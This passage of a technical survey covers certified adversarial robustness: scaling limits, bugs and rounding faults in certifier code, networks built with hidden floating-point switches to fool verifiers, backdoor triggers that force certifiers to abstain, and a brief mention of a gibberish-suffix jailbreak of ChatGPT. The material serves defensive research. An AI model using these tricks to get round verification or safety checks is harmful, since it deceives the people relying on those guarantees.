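A shortage of parameters does not seem to be the first obstacle for today's networks on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes through the data without the usual random crops and flips. One reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but its certified accuracy on test images was much worse at every radius. This fit does not contradict the law of robustness, because the law applies to noisy labels and most CIFAR-10 labels are right.

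More training images reliably raise certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the number of CIFAR-10 images raised it by about 5 percentage points at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. They kept computation constant by training longer on the smaller sets. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. If the trend continued, a gain of 30 points would take six doublings, or 3.2 million images. Their MNIST results suggest that the gains shrink at high accuracy, so the real requirement is probably higher.

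Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, used a diffusion model to generate extra training images for CIFAR-10. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. At the same ℓ2 radius, the generated images raised the certified accuracy of their best network from 64.4% to 69.1%. The gains almost stopped after one million images, whatever the size of the network. By then the networks did about as well on test images as on training images, so more data could help little.

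*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) takes a different view of the bottleneck, arguing that robustness needs more capacity as well as more data and that the best Lipschitz-based methods tend to underfit. The two views are compatible, because a network may be large enough for 50,000 training images but too small for the millions it would need to generalize. Later results support this reading. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 at this radius, far above the level at which the networks of Altstidl and colleagues stopped improving.

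### Certified and attacked accuracy at one radius

The 81.7% is higher than the best accuracies under attack for CIFAR-10, but it isn't directly comparable, because those usually refer to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Such a change can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255, and certified accuracy is much lower for ℓ2 changes of that size.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network. The certified results in the table are from Altstidl and colleagues. All three networks used generated images.

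| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 93.7% | 73.7% | Attacked |
| SortNet | 54.8% | 41.8% | Certified |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 62.0% | 37.5% | Certified |

Interval-trained networks do no better. SortNet already held the record for certified accuracy at this radius, 40.4%, before Altstidl and colleagues improved it. They also tried a bound-propagation method related to interval training, and generated data made it much worse. Randomized smoothing reached 24% certified accuracy in Salman and colleagues' 2019 results.

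The gap between the adversarially trained network and SortNet is 32 points. Part of it may arise because SortNet's bound is too loose to certify some robust images. A loose bound can explain at most 13 points, because SortNet classifies only 54.8% of unaltered images correctly and no proof method could certify more than that. At least 19 points must therefore come from SortNet's lower accuracy, or from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed on the other network.

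Most of those 19 points are probably lost accuracy rather than missed attacks. For missed attacks to explain the gap, a better attack would have to succeed on about a quarter of the images that survived AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that a simple 40-step gradient attack usually leaves accuracy only about 1 point higher than AutoAttack does, so AutoAttack's additional attacks find few extra failures. This evidence covers only known attacks, and as Mangal and colleagues put it, attacked accuracy depends on when someone measures it.

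Researchers can test each explanation separately:

- To measure how loose a certificate is, they can attack the certified network itself and compare the two figures. For small networks, an exact method such as LipMIP shows how much of the looseness comes from the slope bound. The largest LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.7% at the ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so a perfect certificate could add at most 11 points to its 81.7%.
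- To find out whether attacks miss, they can run a stronger attack or a complete verifier on the adversarially trained network. The verifier would settle the matter, but networks of this size are beyond current tools.
- To find out what the slope limit costs, they can keep the architecture fixed and change the loss. Prach and Lampert built one 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another.

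The last experiment shows that a slope limit alone reduces clean accuracy only slightly, which makes sense because rescaling the scores is enough to meet the limit. Accuracy falls more when training must also produce margins wide enough to certify a useful radius on new images.

### Does attacked accuracy have a ceiling?

Adversarial training is also far from perfect, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much further scale could take it. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted formulas such as

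loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. They also modelled the quality of the generated images. The fit predicts that attacked accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data.

Their record network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction of 10³⁰ extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes the same kind of network and training, though better methods can improve results without more computation. In their own work, a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder beat it by about 1 point with the same training computation. The prediction is best read as an argument against relying on scale alone.

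A study of human accuracy gives better evidence for a ceiling below 100%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images on which the record network had failed. The people were right on about 64% of them. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The study was small, and its participants knew its purpose.

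These invalid images also qualify the finding that classes lie far apart. No CIFAR-10 test image is within 0.22 of a training image from another class, but that figure covers only images in the dataset. A change of 0.031 (8/255) can still turn a picture of a horse into one that people label differently. A certificate at 8/255 for such a picture would guarantee the wrong answer on part of the ball, as with the hand-edited digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

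Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.5% and the estimated accuracy for people to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images explain why the ceiling is below 100% but not why the network is less accurate than people.

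## When the certifying program itself is wrong

The theorems behind certified radii assume real numbers and exact norms, but the programs that compute the certificates round most results and stop iterative calculations early. If the resulting errors make a slope bound slightly too low or a margin slightly too high, a program can certify a radius that contains an adversarial example even though the theorem is correct.

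### Estimating a norm from below

Many certificates depend on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix M can stretch a vector. Programs often estimate this norm with the power method, which starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. Each replacement turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. Because M stretches no vector by more than the spectral norm, the estimate approaches the norm from below and is too small if the program stops early.

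Suppose M has singular values 2 and 1.9, and the starting vector has equal components along the two corresponding directions. M stretches this vector by √((2² + 1.9²)/2) = 1.951, which is 2.5% below the true norm of 2. If the norm of each of 20 layers is underestimated by the same proportion, the product of the norms is too small and the certified radius is about 1.65 times its correct value. Because the two singular values are close, ten steps of the power method raise the estimate only to 1.989, and the radius is still 12% too large.

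An inflated radius may still be correct, because the product of the norms often overstates the network's slope. But this overstatement is small in 1-Lipschitz networks. Some of their layers divide the weights by the power method's estimate, as Brau and colleagues describe, so an estimate that is too low leaves the norm above 1. In the example, dividing by 1.951 gives a norm of 1.025.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. Each step replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n steps, the program takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the final matrix's spectral norm. It then takes the 2ⁿ-th root to get a bound for the original M. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate, so the bound tightens quickly.

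| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.951 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 1.956 | 2.321 |
| 2 | 1.961 | 2.131 |
| 5 | 1.974 | 2.001 |

A Gram step multiplies two matrices, so it takes far more computation than a power step. But to compute a certificate, the program only has to do this once, after training.

### Three faults in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray's *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports three exploitable faults in the reference code for GloRo, the method that adds an "uncertain" class to the network.

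The first error is in the power method. After each step, the code divides the vector v by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for ordinary weights. But if a layer's only weight is 10⁻⁵, one step shrinks v to a length of 10⁻¹⁰. The added term is then ten times the length, so the estimated norm comes out too low.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer, which leaves the true slope essentially unchanged. The GloRo code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, compared with 62.8% for the unaltered GloRo network. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682.

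The second fault is that, when finding the runner-up class, the code excludes every class tied for the highest score instead of only the winner. If all the scores are equal, no runner-up remains and the code certifies the input at any radius, even though the input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, even for an honestly trained network.

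The third fault is rounding. When weights are around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest positive value a 32-bit float can hold at full precision, the computed slope bound rounds to 0, so the code certifies every input at every radius.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them to 16 decimal places after each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. The new guess is never below √x. Starting from 2, the guesses for √2 are 1.5, 1.417 and 1.41422.

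Dafny checked that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, no change of length ε or less to an input with those scores can alter the decision. The proof takes some standard mathematical facts as axioms, and users must trust Dafny itself. A larger gap is that the proof assumes the network computes its scores exactly, while the real network rounds. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers usually add.

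Computing the slope bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified 95.74% of MNIST images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, the figures were 46.12% and 46.42%. The power method therefore can't have produced many false certificates on these honestly trained networks.

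The restriction to simple networks lowers accuracy much more. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.95%, while the best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite at this radius is 78.1%.

### Rounding at the edge of the radius

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples in the gap between the true radius and a computed radius that rounding had made too large. They began with linear classifiers, for which the radius formula is exact. They moved each input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring points that differed only in the last digits of their coordinates.

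The search succeeded for about half of the random linear classifiers with many inputs. On classifiers that separate two MNIST digits, it succeeded for up to 23% of images. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a computed length of 333.6087764918924.

Rounding can also make the attacker's change look shorter than it is. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on its length, the success rates fell to about 5% for random classifiers and at most 0.16% for MNIST.

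They also tested an exact verifier, based on mixed-integer programming, at radii equal to the computed lengths of successful attacks. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 100 hidden units, it wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. Their results for randomized smoothing are harder to interpret. At the highest noise level, the attack succeeded on 21% of certified images with 100 noisy copies but only 4.8% with 10,000, so sampling error probably explains much of the effect.

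Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably correct for rounding error, because the error depends on the network and the input. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with a rounding error of around 1,000. That is tiny relative to the classifier's radius of more than 10¹⁶, but no fixed constant suits both this classifier and an ordinary one.

Outward rounding solves the problem. The program replaces each number with an interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and returns the lower end of the final interval for the radius. With four decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.3333 to 0.3334. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

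An error in the thirteenth decimal place of the computed radius will rarely matter for ordinary image files. Their pixel values change in whole brightness steps, so the squared ℓ2 distance between two images, measured in steps, is a whole number. The error matters only if a possible distance falls between the true radius and the computed one.

Looser verifiers are also less sensitive to rounding, because their slack can absorb small errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) compares two verifiers on 32 MNIST images and on altered versions designed to expose rounding errors. MIPVerify, an exact verifier, certified every image in both sets. CROWN, which uses linear relaxation, certified 29 of the originals and none of the altered versions. But it failed on a network built specifically to mislead it.

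### Networks built to deceive a certifier

A malicious designer can turn a tiny rounding error into a large change in a network's behaviour. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) did this by exploiting the way a computer's sum can depend on the order of addition. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0 because the computer rounds 10¹⁷ + 1 to 10¹⁷.

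They used such a sum as a hidden switch in an MNIST network. When the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. The deployed network adds the 1 last, so the switch works, but the verifier's solver adds the terms in a different order and doesn't detect it. MIPVerify reported that ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because an attacker can always brighten that pixel.

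Weights of 10¹⁷ are easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues could hide them by spreading the multiplication over many layers. With 50 layers, weights averaging about 2 were enough.

Their repair changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge numbers then differ by far more than 1 instead of cancelling, so the order of addition stops mattering. This disables the switch in about half the cases. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of test images. Accuracy on ordinary images did not change. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defense, and argue that a reliable verifier must model every detail of the deployed computation, including the order of addition. That order can differ between machines, so a proof for one deployment may not hold for another.

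Randomized smoothing has a similar weakness. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier that subtracts a fixed number *a* from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the input. The check would always pass in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it passes for almost every noisy copy of *a* and often fails for noisy copies of other numbers.

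For a = 0.82 and noise of 0.5, the standard calculation certified a radius of 1.26. Only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed the check, so the vote at 0, which is 0.82 away, went to the other class. Voráček and Hein extended this trick to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their classifier received a certified ℓ2 radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use the trick to pass an official robustness test on images it had obtained in advance.

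The repair draws the noisy pixel values directly as whole numbers, using the probabilities that rounded Gaussian noise would give. This is equivalent to smoothing a base classifier that first rounds its input, so the original theorem still applies. When the program reused the same noise for every image, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 without the repair. On ordinary networks, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

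Rounding is a bigger problem when a company wants to keep its network secret. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a customer that a certificate is valid without revealing the weights. These proofs usually represent fractions with whole numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, and they lose more precision than floating-point arithmetic. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Azkaban* that earlier protocols ignored this loss and could accept false certificates. Their system uses interval operations that remain sound in finite fields. Soundness is especially important here because the customer cannot inspect the weights for suspicious values.

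### Honest networks and low precision

Most of the large failures above required someone to build or alter a network to cause them. These failures matter most when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat, for example to pass a safety test. The fault with ties is an exception, because an attacker can exploit it in an ordinary network by choosing the input. The other effects measured on ordinary networks were small.

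Low-precision arithmetic could make rounding errors larger. Voráček and Hein expect errors of only around 10⁻⁸ per layer in Lipschitz networks with 32-bit numbers, because a network with a small slope does not amplify them. With 16-bit half precision, each rounding can change a value by up to one part in 2,048. If a layer's output has an ℓ2 length of 100, rounding can move it by up to 0.05, which can reduce the final margin by 0.07. Three such errors in the worst direction would use up the margin of 0.2 needed to certify an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Most of these errors should cancel out in a network not designed to exploit rounding, but a guarantee cannot depend on that.

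Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt, their 1-Lipschitz network, in low precision. Its certificates depend only on the final weights and on how the network computes its scores, so low-precision training does not in itself invalidate them. But the theorem requires the stored matrices to have a norm of at most 1. The shortest series that their optimizer uses for the matrix exponential can lengthen vectors but never shorten them, so its errors can push the norm above 1. The optimizer regularly resets the matrices to orthogonal ones, which removes this drift except for rounding error.

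An engineer can allow for the remaining error by computing an upper bound on the norm of each stored matrix and dividing the certified radius by the product of these bounds. For a network with 64 matrices, each with a bound of at most 1.0001, this reduces the radius by at most 0.64%. Computing the scores with outward rounding would cover the errors made when the network runs.

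## Attacks that a valid certificate does not rule out

A correct certificate does not cover changes to the input larger than the certified radius, and many such changes are hard to see. An attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may also settle for preventing the classifier from answering.

### Certifying the input that arrives

A deployed classifier computes any certified radius around the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose the radius is 0.5. If the attacker changed the original image by less than 0.5, the classifier would have given the original the same label. The certificate does not guarantee this if the attacker changed the image by 2.

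Mangal and colleagues consider systems that answer only when they can certify a radius ε at the received input. They prove that if the attacker can move inputs by at most ε, every answer matches the classifier's answer for the original input. The answer can still be wrong, because the classifier may have been wrong about the original.

A certified radius of ε/2 is enough to guarantee that a perturbation of size up to ε has not changed the answer, if the system would also have answered on the original input. Leino and colleagues prove that a GloRo network that abstains whenever it cannot certify a radius of ε/2 never gives different answers to two inputs within ε of each other, because their certified balls share a point.

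Published certified accuracies are measured on unaltered test images, so they do not show how often a system that answers only when it can certify the result will still answer under attack. With a global slope bound, moving an input by some distance lowers its certified radius by at most that distance. An image therefore needs a certified radius of 2ε to guarantee that a radius of ε remains after a move of ε.

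BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network discussed earlier, certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 57.2% at twice that radius. If it answers for every image, at least 70.6% of its answers stay correct under any attack of length up to 36/255. If it refuses to answer when it cannot certify its decision at 36/255, only 57.2% of images are sure to get a correct answer under the same attacks. The attacker may be able to cause refusals, but not errors, on the 13.4% of images certified at the smaller radius but not the larger one.

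### Forcing a system to abstain

A system that abstains needs a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and an attacker can force the system to use it. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes such an attack, which tampers with the training data so that the network reacts to a hidden trigger. The certifier worked normally on inputs without the trigger but could not prove most predictions robust when the trigger was present. Tampering with 1% of the training data lowered the share of predictions certified as robust by up to 95 percentage points, and existing defenses against backdoors had little or no effect.

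An attack that makes the certifier abstain does not break any guarantee, since abstaining is the correct output. But if a system normally sends 5% of its inputs to human reviewers and an attacker makes it send all of them, the reviewers have twenty times as much work. Some systems, such as a car that must detect obstacles in real time, cannot wait for a person and have no good fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues also point out that certifying a test set before deployment does not reveal the problem, because the test images do not contain the trigger.

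### Large radii around wrong answers

An attacker who can move the input far enough can place it deep inside the region of a wrong class, where it has a large and valid certified radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents an attack that produces such inputs. The attack allows changes that are large in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ but keeps them smooth and limits shifts in colour, so the image still looks natural. It searches for an image that the system both misclassifies and certifies. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate with a large radius.

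For randomized smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues compared the average certified ℓ2 radii of unaltered images with those of attacked images.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
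| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii than clean images at every noise level, so rejecting inputs with small radii would remove more clean images than attacked ones. On ImageNet, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because it targeted only 10 of the 999 wrong classes to save computation.

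The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which certifies ℓ∞ radii. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the larger networks certified the correct label for about 29% of unaltered images on average and a wrong label for about 33% of attacked ones.

An attacker must make a larger change if the attacked image is to be certified too. The certified balls around two inputs with different classes cannot overlap, so the distance between the inputs is at least the sum of the balls' radii. If the original has a radius of 1.04 and the attacked image has a radius of 0.64, the attacker moved the image by at least 1.68. But on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a change of that length can be as small as about one brightness step per pixel value.

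Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that a certificate cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. They note that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a decision boundary, but no theorem guarantees this, and the CIFAR-10 results above show the opposite. They argue that the only reliable information a certification method gives an operator is the absence of a certificate. This goes too far. If something outside the classifier limits the attacker to changes smaller than the radius, a certificate does show that the attack did not change the predicted class, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

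Publishing the radius can also help an attacker, who can then skip searching within it. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) reports that an attack using this information reduced the median size of successful changes by more than 10%, and therefore recommends showing certificates only to trusted users.

### Comparing radii in different norms

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. The ℓ2 lengths below are for values between 0 and 1.

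| Change | ℓ2 length | ℓ∞ length |
|---|---|---|
| Change every value by 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.016 |
| Change each value by 0.5 under a 40 by 40 pixel sticker | 35 | 0.5 |
| Brighten every value by 0.1 | 39 | 0.1 |
| Shift one-pixel black and white stripes by one pixel | 388 | 1 |

Certified ℓ2 radii for ImageNet are usually between 0.14 and 1. A common ℓ∞ attack changes each pixel value by up to 4/255, which can move an image at least six times as far as these certificates cover. An attacker who stays within an ℓ2 radius of 1 can change only 4,064 pixel values by 4/255, or 2.7% of the image, and one who stays within 0.14 can change only 81.

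An ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 may still fail. An ℓ2 certificate covers every direction, including the classifier's weakest, and an attacker who can change each value only slightly may not be able to move far in that direction. Suppose one class's lead over another is linear and falls to zero at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1. If the slope is spread evenly over all the pixel values, changing each by two thirds of a brightness step is enough to flip the decision. If the lead depends on a single value, the attacker has to change that value from black to white. Both classifiers have the same ℓ2 radius, but only the first fails against the ℓ∞ attack.

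Neither the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 nor the ℓ∞ ball contains the other. For example, changing one value from black to white stays within the ℓ2 ball but falls outside the ℓ∞ ball. The ratio of 6.1 to 1 therefore means that the certificate does not settle whether the ℓ∞ attack can succeed, and should not be read as showing that the classifier is six times too weak.

### Shifts, rotations and patches

Some changes that people hardly notice are far outside any ball that a useful classifier could certify. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving an image by one pixel, which is a large change in every ℓp norm for most images. The stripes in the table are an extreme case, since the shift swaps black and white at every pixel.

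A certificate can use a different measure of change, which helps where enlarging the ball would not. The rotations of an image do not form a norm ball, but each is described by a single angle, and Mangal and colleagues point to research that bounds the angle instead of the pixels. The slope argument still applies, so if the winning class leads by 3 and its lead changes by at most 0.5 per degree, the decision is safe for rotations of less than 6 degrees. The same method works for uniform brightening, which also depends on one number. Each of these certificates covers only its own kind of change, so defending against an attacker who rotates an image and adds a little noise requires a certificate for the combination.

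Voting can provide a guarantee against patches. Suppose a system classifies 224 vertical bands of a photograph separately and counts each result as a vote. Each band is 19 pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. At worst, it moves all 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. If the winner leads by more than 100 votes, no patch of that width can change the answer, regardless of its content or position. The drawback is that every band must be recognizable on its own.

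Attacks that use physical objects are harder to certify against. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that cause a vehicle to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A patch certificate covers such an object only if the object stays within the assumed size in the camera's image. The certificate does not cover changes in the rest of the scene, such as shadows or a different viewing angle.

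An attacker may not need a carefully computed perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues observe that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. No classifier can detect a sign that is not visible in the camera image, so the car has to be safe even when the sign is missing.

### Certificates for edits to text

Text has no natural ℓ2 distance, because inserting a character changes the length of the input. A better measure is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes the first Lipschitz certificate for this distance.

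Their network turns each character into a vector, called an embedding, and applies a convolution to the sequence. To bound the effect of one edit, they need a distance between sequences of different lengths. They pair up entries of the two sequences, add the distances between paired entries to the norms of unpaired ones, and take the smallest total over all pairings. Replacing a character then moves the embedded sequence by at most the largest distance between two embeddings, and inserting or deleting one moves it by at most the largest embedding norm. The larger of these two numbers bounds how much one edit can change the embedding layer's output. They then bound how much each later layer can stretch this distance and multiply all the bounds together, as in image networks.

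Dividing each layer by its bound gives a network whose lead, the gap between its top two class scores, changes by at most 1 per edit. If the lead is 2.7, two edits therefore cannot change the decision. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the network classified 74.8% of texts correctly, and its certificates covered 38.8% of texts for one edit and 13.9% for two.

A text has up to 85,686 neighbours one edit away, so checking them all is slow but feasible. This check found that 62.1% of the texts were correctly classified and robust to one edit, 23 percentage points more than the slope bound certified. It took 29 seconds per text, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the certificate. For two edits, the full check was too slow to finish.

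Certified accuracy varied widely between datasets. For two character edits, the best result was 75.3% on a small sample of fake news articles but only 1.8% on short film reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found longer texts easier to certify, which they attribute to one character having less effect on the meaning of a long text. Forcing the network to be 1-Lipschitz also lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 86–89% to 63–67%.

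Smoothing offers another route. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes parts of the input at random, classifies what remains and takes a vote over many such copies. Suppose each symbol disappears with probability p. After r edits, there is a chance of at least pʳ that the deletions remove every edited symbol, and the classifier then sees a text that the original could also have produced. The winner's share of the vote, μ, can therefore fall to no less than

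μ − 1 + pʳ.

With μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, this stays above one half for up to 5 edits. With p = 0.99, the limit rises to 59 edits, but the classifier then receives only about 1% of the text. As with Gaussian noise, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *CERT-ED* (2024) also derives an edit-distance certificate for text from random deletion.

### Larger models

Certificates for one or two edits cover much smaller changes than those made by attacks that work on large language models. Mangal and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which adding a string of gibberish to a request led ChatGPT to produce harmful text it would otherwise have refused to write. They note that large multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, are also vulnerable. A system that uses random deletion and has a vote share of 0.95 would have to delete 99.4% of the text to cover an added string of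 100 characters.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify networks with a single convolutional layer. They explain that their method does not extend to transformers because attention lacks a slope bound and because the tokenizer groups characters into larger units before they reach the network. Changing one character can change how its neighbours are grouped, so a small edit to the text may be a larger edit to the network's input.

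A very large model can still have a certificate. LipNeXt, the image classifier described earlier, has 2 billion parameters, and randomized smoothing can treat a model of any size as a black box if the operator can run it many times. A chatbot is harder to certify mainly because it writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It has no margin between two class scores, and noisy copies of a request will rarely produce identical replies. An operator could certify a separate filter that sorts requests into "allow" and "refuse", but the guarantee would cover only the filter's decision.

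### When the true class changes inside the ball

A certificate can also cover inputs that should get a different label. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", and a classifier that is provably stable against one-letter changes gives both sentences the same label. The hand-edited digits of Tramèr and colleagues, described earlier, show the same failure in images.

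They also automated the attack. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, then changed each pixel of the digit by at most 0.4 to bring it closer to that image. People labelled 37 of the altered images differently from the originals. The network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius matched the original labels on 96% of the altered images, but matched the people's labels on only 63%.

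On the images whose label had changed, an undefended network's output matched the human label 51% of the time. For Binary-ABS, a defense that keeps 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks of this size, the figure was 8%. The larger the changes a network was trained to resist, the more often it missed real changes of class. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem, but the robust networks still did worse than the undefended one.

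These networks do well on the ordinary test set because shortcuts work on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after pixel changes of 0.4, but has little to do with whether a shape is really an 8.

No radius perfectly separates harmless changes from harmful ones, because a small ball leaves out harmless changes, such as a shift by one pixel, and a large ball includes harmful ones. A perfect distance would put every image of a cat closer to every other image of a cat than to any image of a dog. With such a distance, one could classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the distance is as hard as classifying the images.

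On ImageNet, attacks that replace the object in an image don't matter much yet, because current certified radii are too small to include them. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size was imperceptible. Both replacements required changes about 20 times the largest radii researchers usually certify on ImageNet.

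### Is a norm ball worth certifying?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that norm balls are a poor model of real attackers. They looked for a compelling example of a real system whose attackers are limited to changes too small to notice, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers want the stream to stay up. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, and an attacker can change malware in any way that keeps it working.

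Robustness inside a norm ball does not necessarily carry over to other changes. One adversarially trained MNIST network had resisted every published attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% under an attack that altered only the background around the digits, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

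The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong, and a defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that any loss of accuracy should count as a loss of security unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that attackers can exploit some errors far more easily than others, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present.

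As a rough calculation, suppose an ordinary ImageNet network classifies 85% of clean images correctly and fails under every attack. The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly and has 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. If attackers stay within that radius, LipNeXt is guaranteed to make fewer errors overall only if more than about 40% of the images come from attackers. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy, so the threshold against an ordinary network with 97% clean accuracy is 5%. If attackers can exceed the radius, the certified accuracy does not guarantee anything about their images.

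Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within norm balls as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can change an image freely can also change it slightly, so a classifier that fails against slight changes is not secure. They add that a proof needs a precise definition of which changes count as small, and that nobody has such a definition for visual similarity in general. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker might fool both networks at once.

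The argument about definitions is sound, and it is supported by the fact that no simple distance can be perfect. The minimum-requirement argument is a weaker case for deployment, because meeting the requirement improves security only if it blocks the attacker's easiest route. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that robustness in a norm ball can improve robustness to other changes, but the MNIST results show that this can fail completely. Their theorem on certified accuracy also assumes that the true class is constant throughout the ball, which is false for the edited digits.

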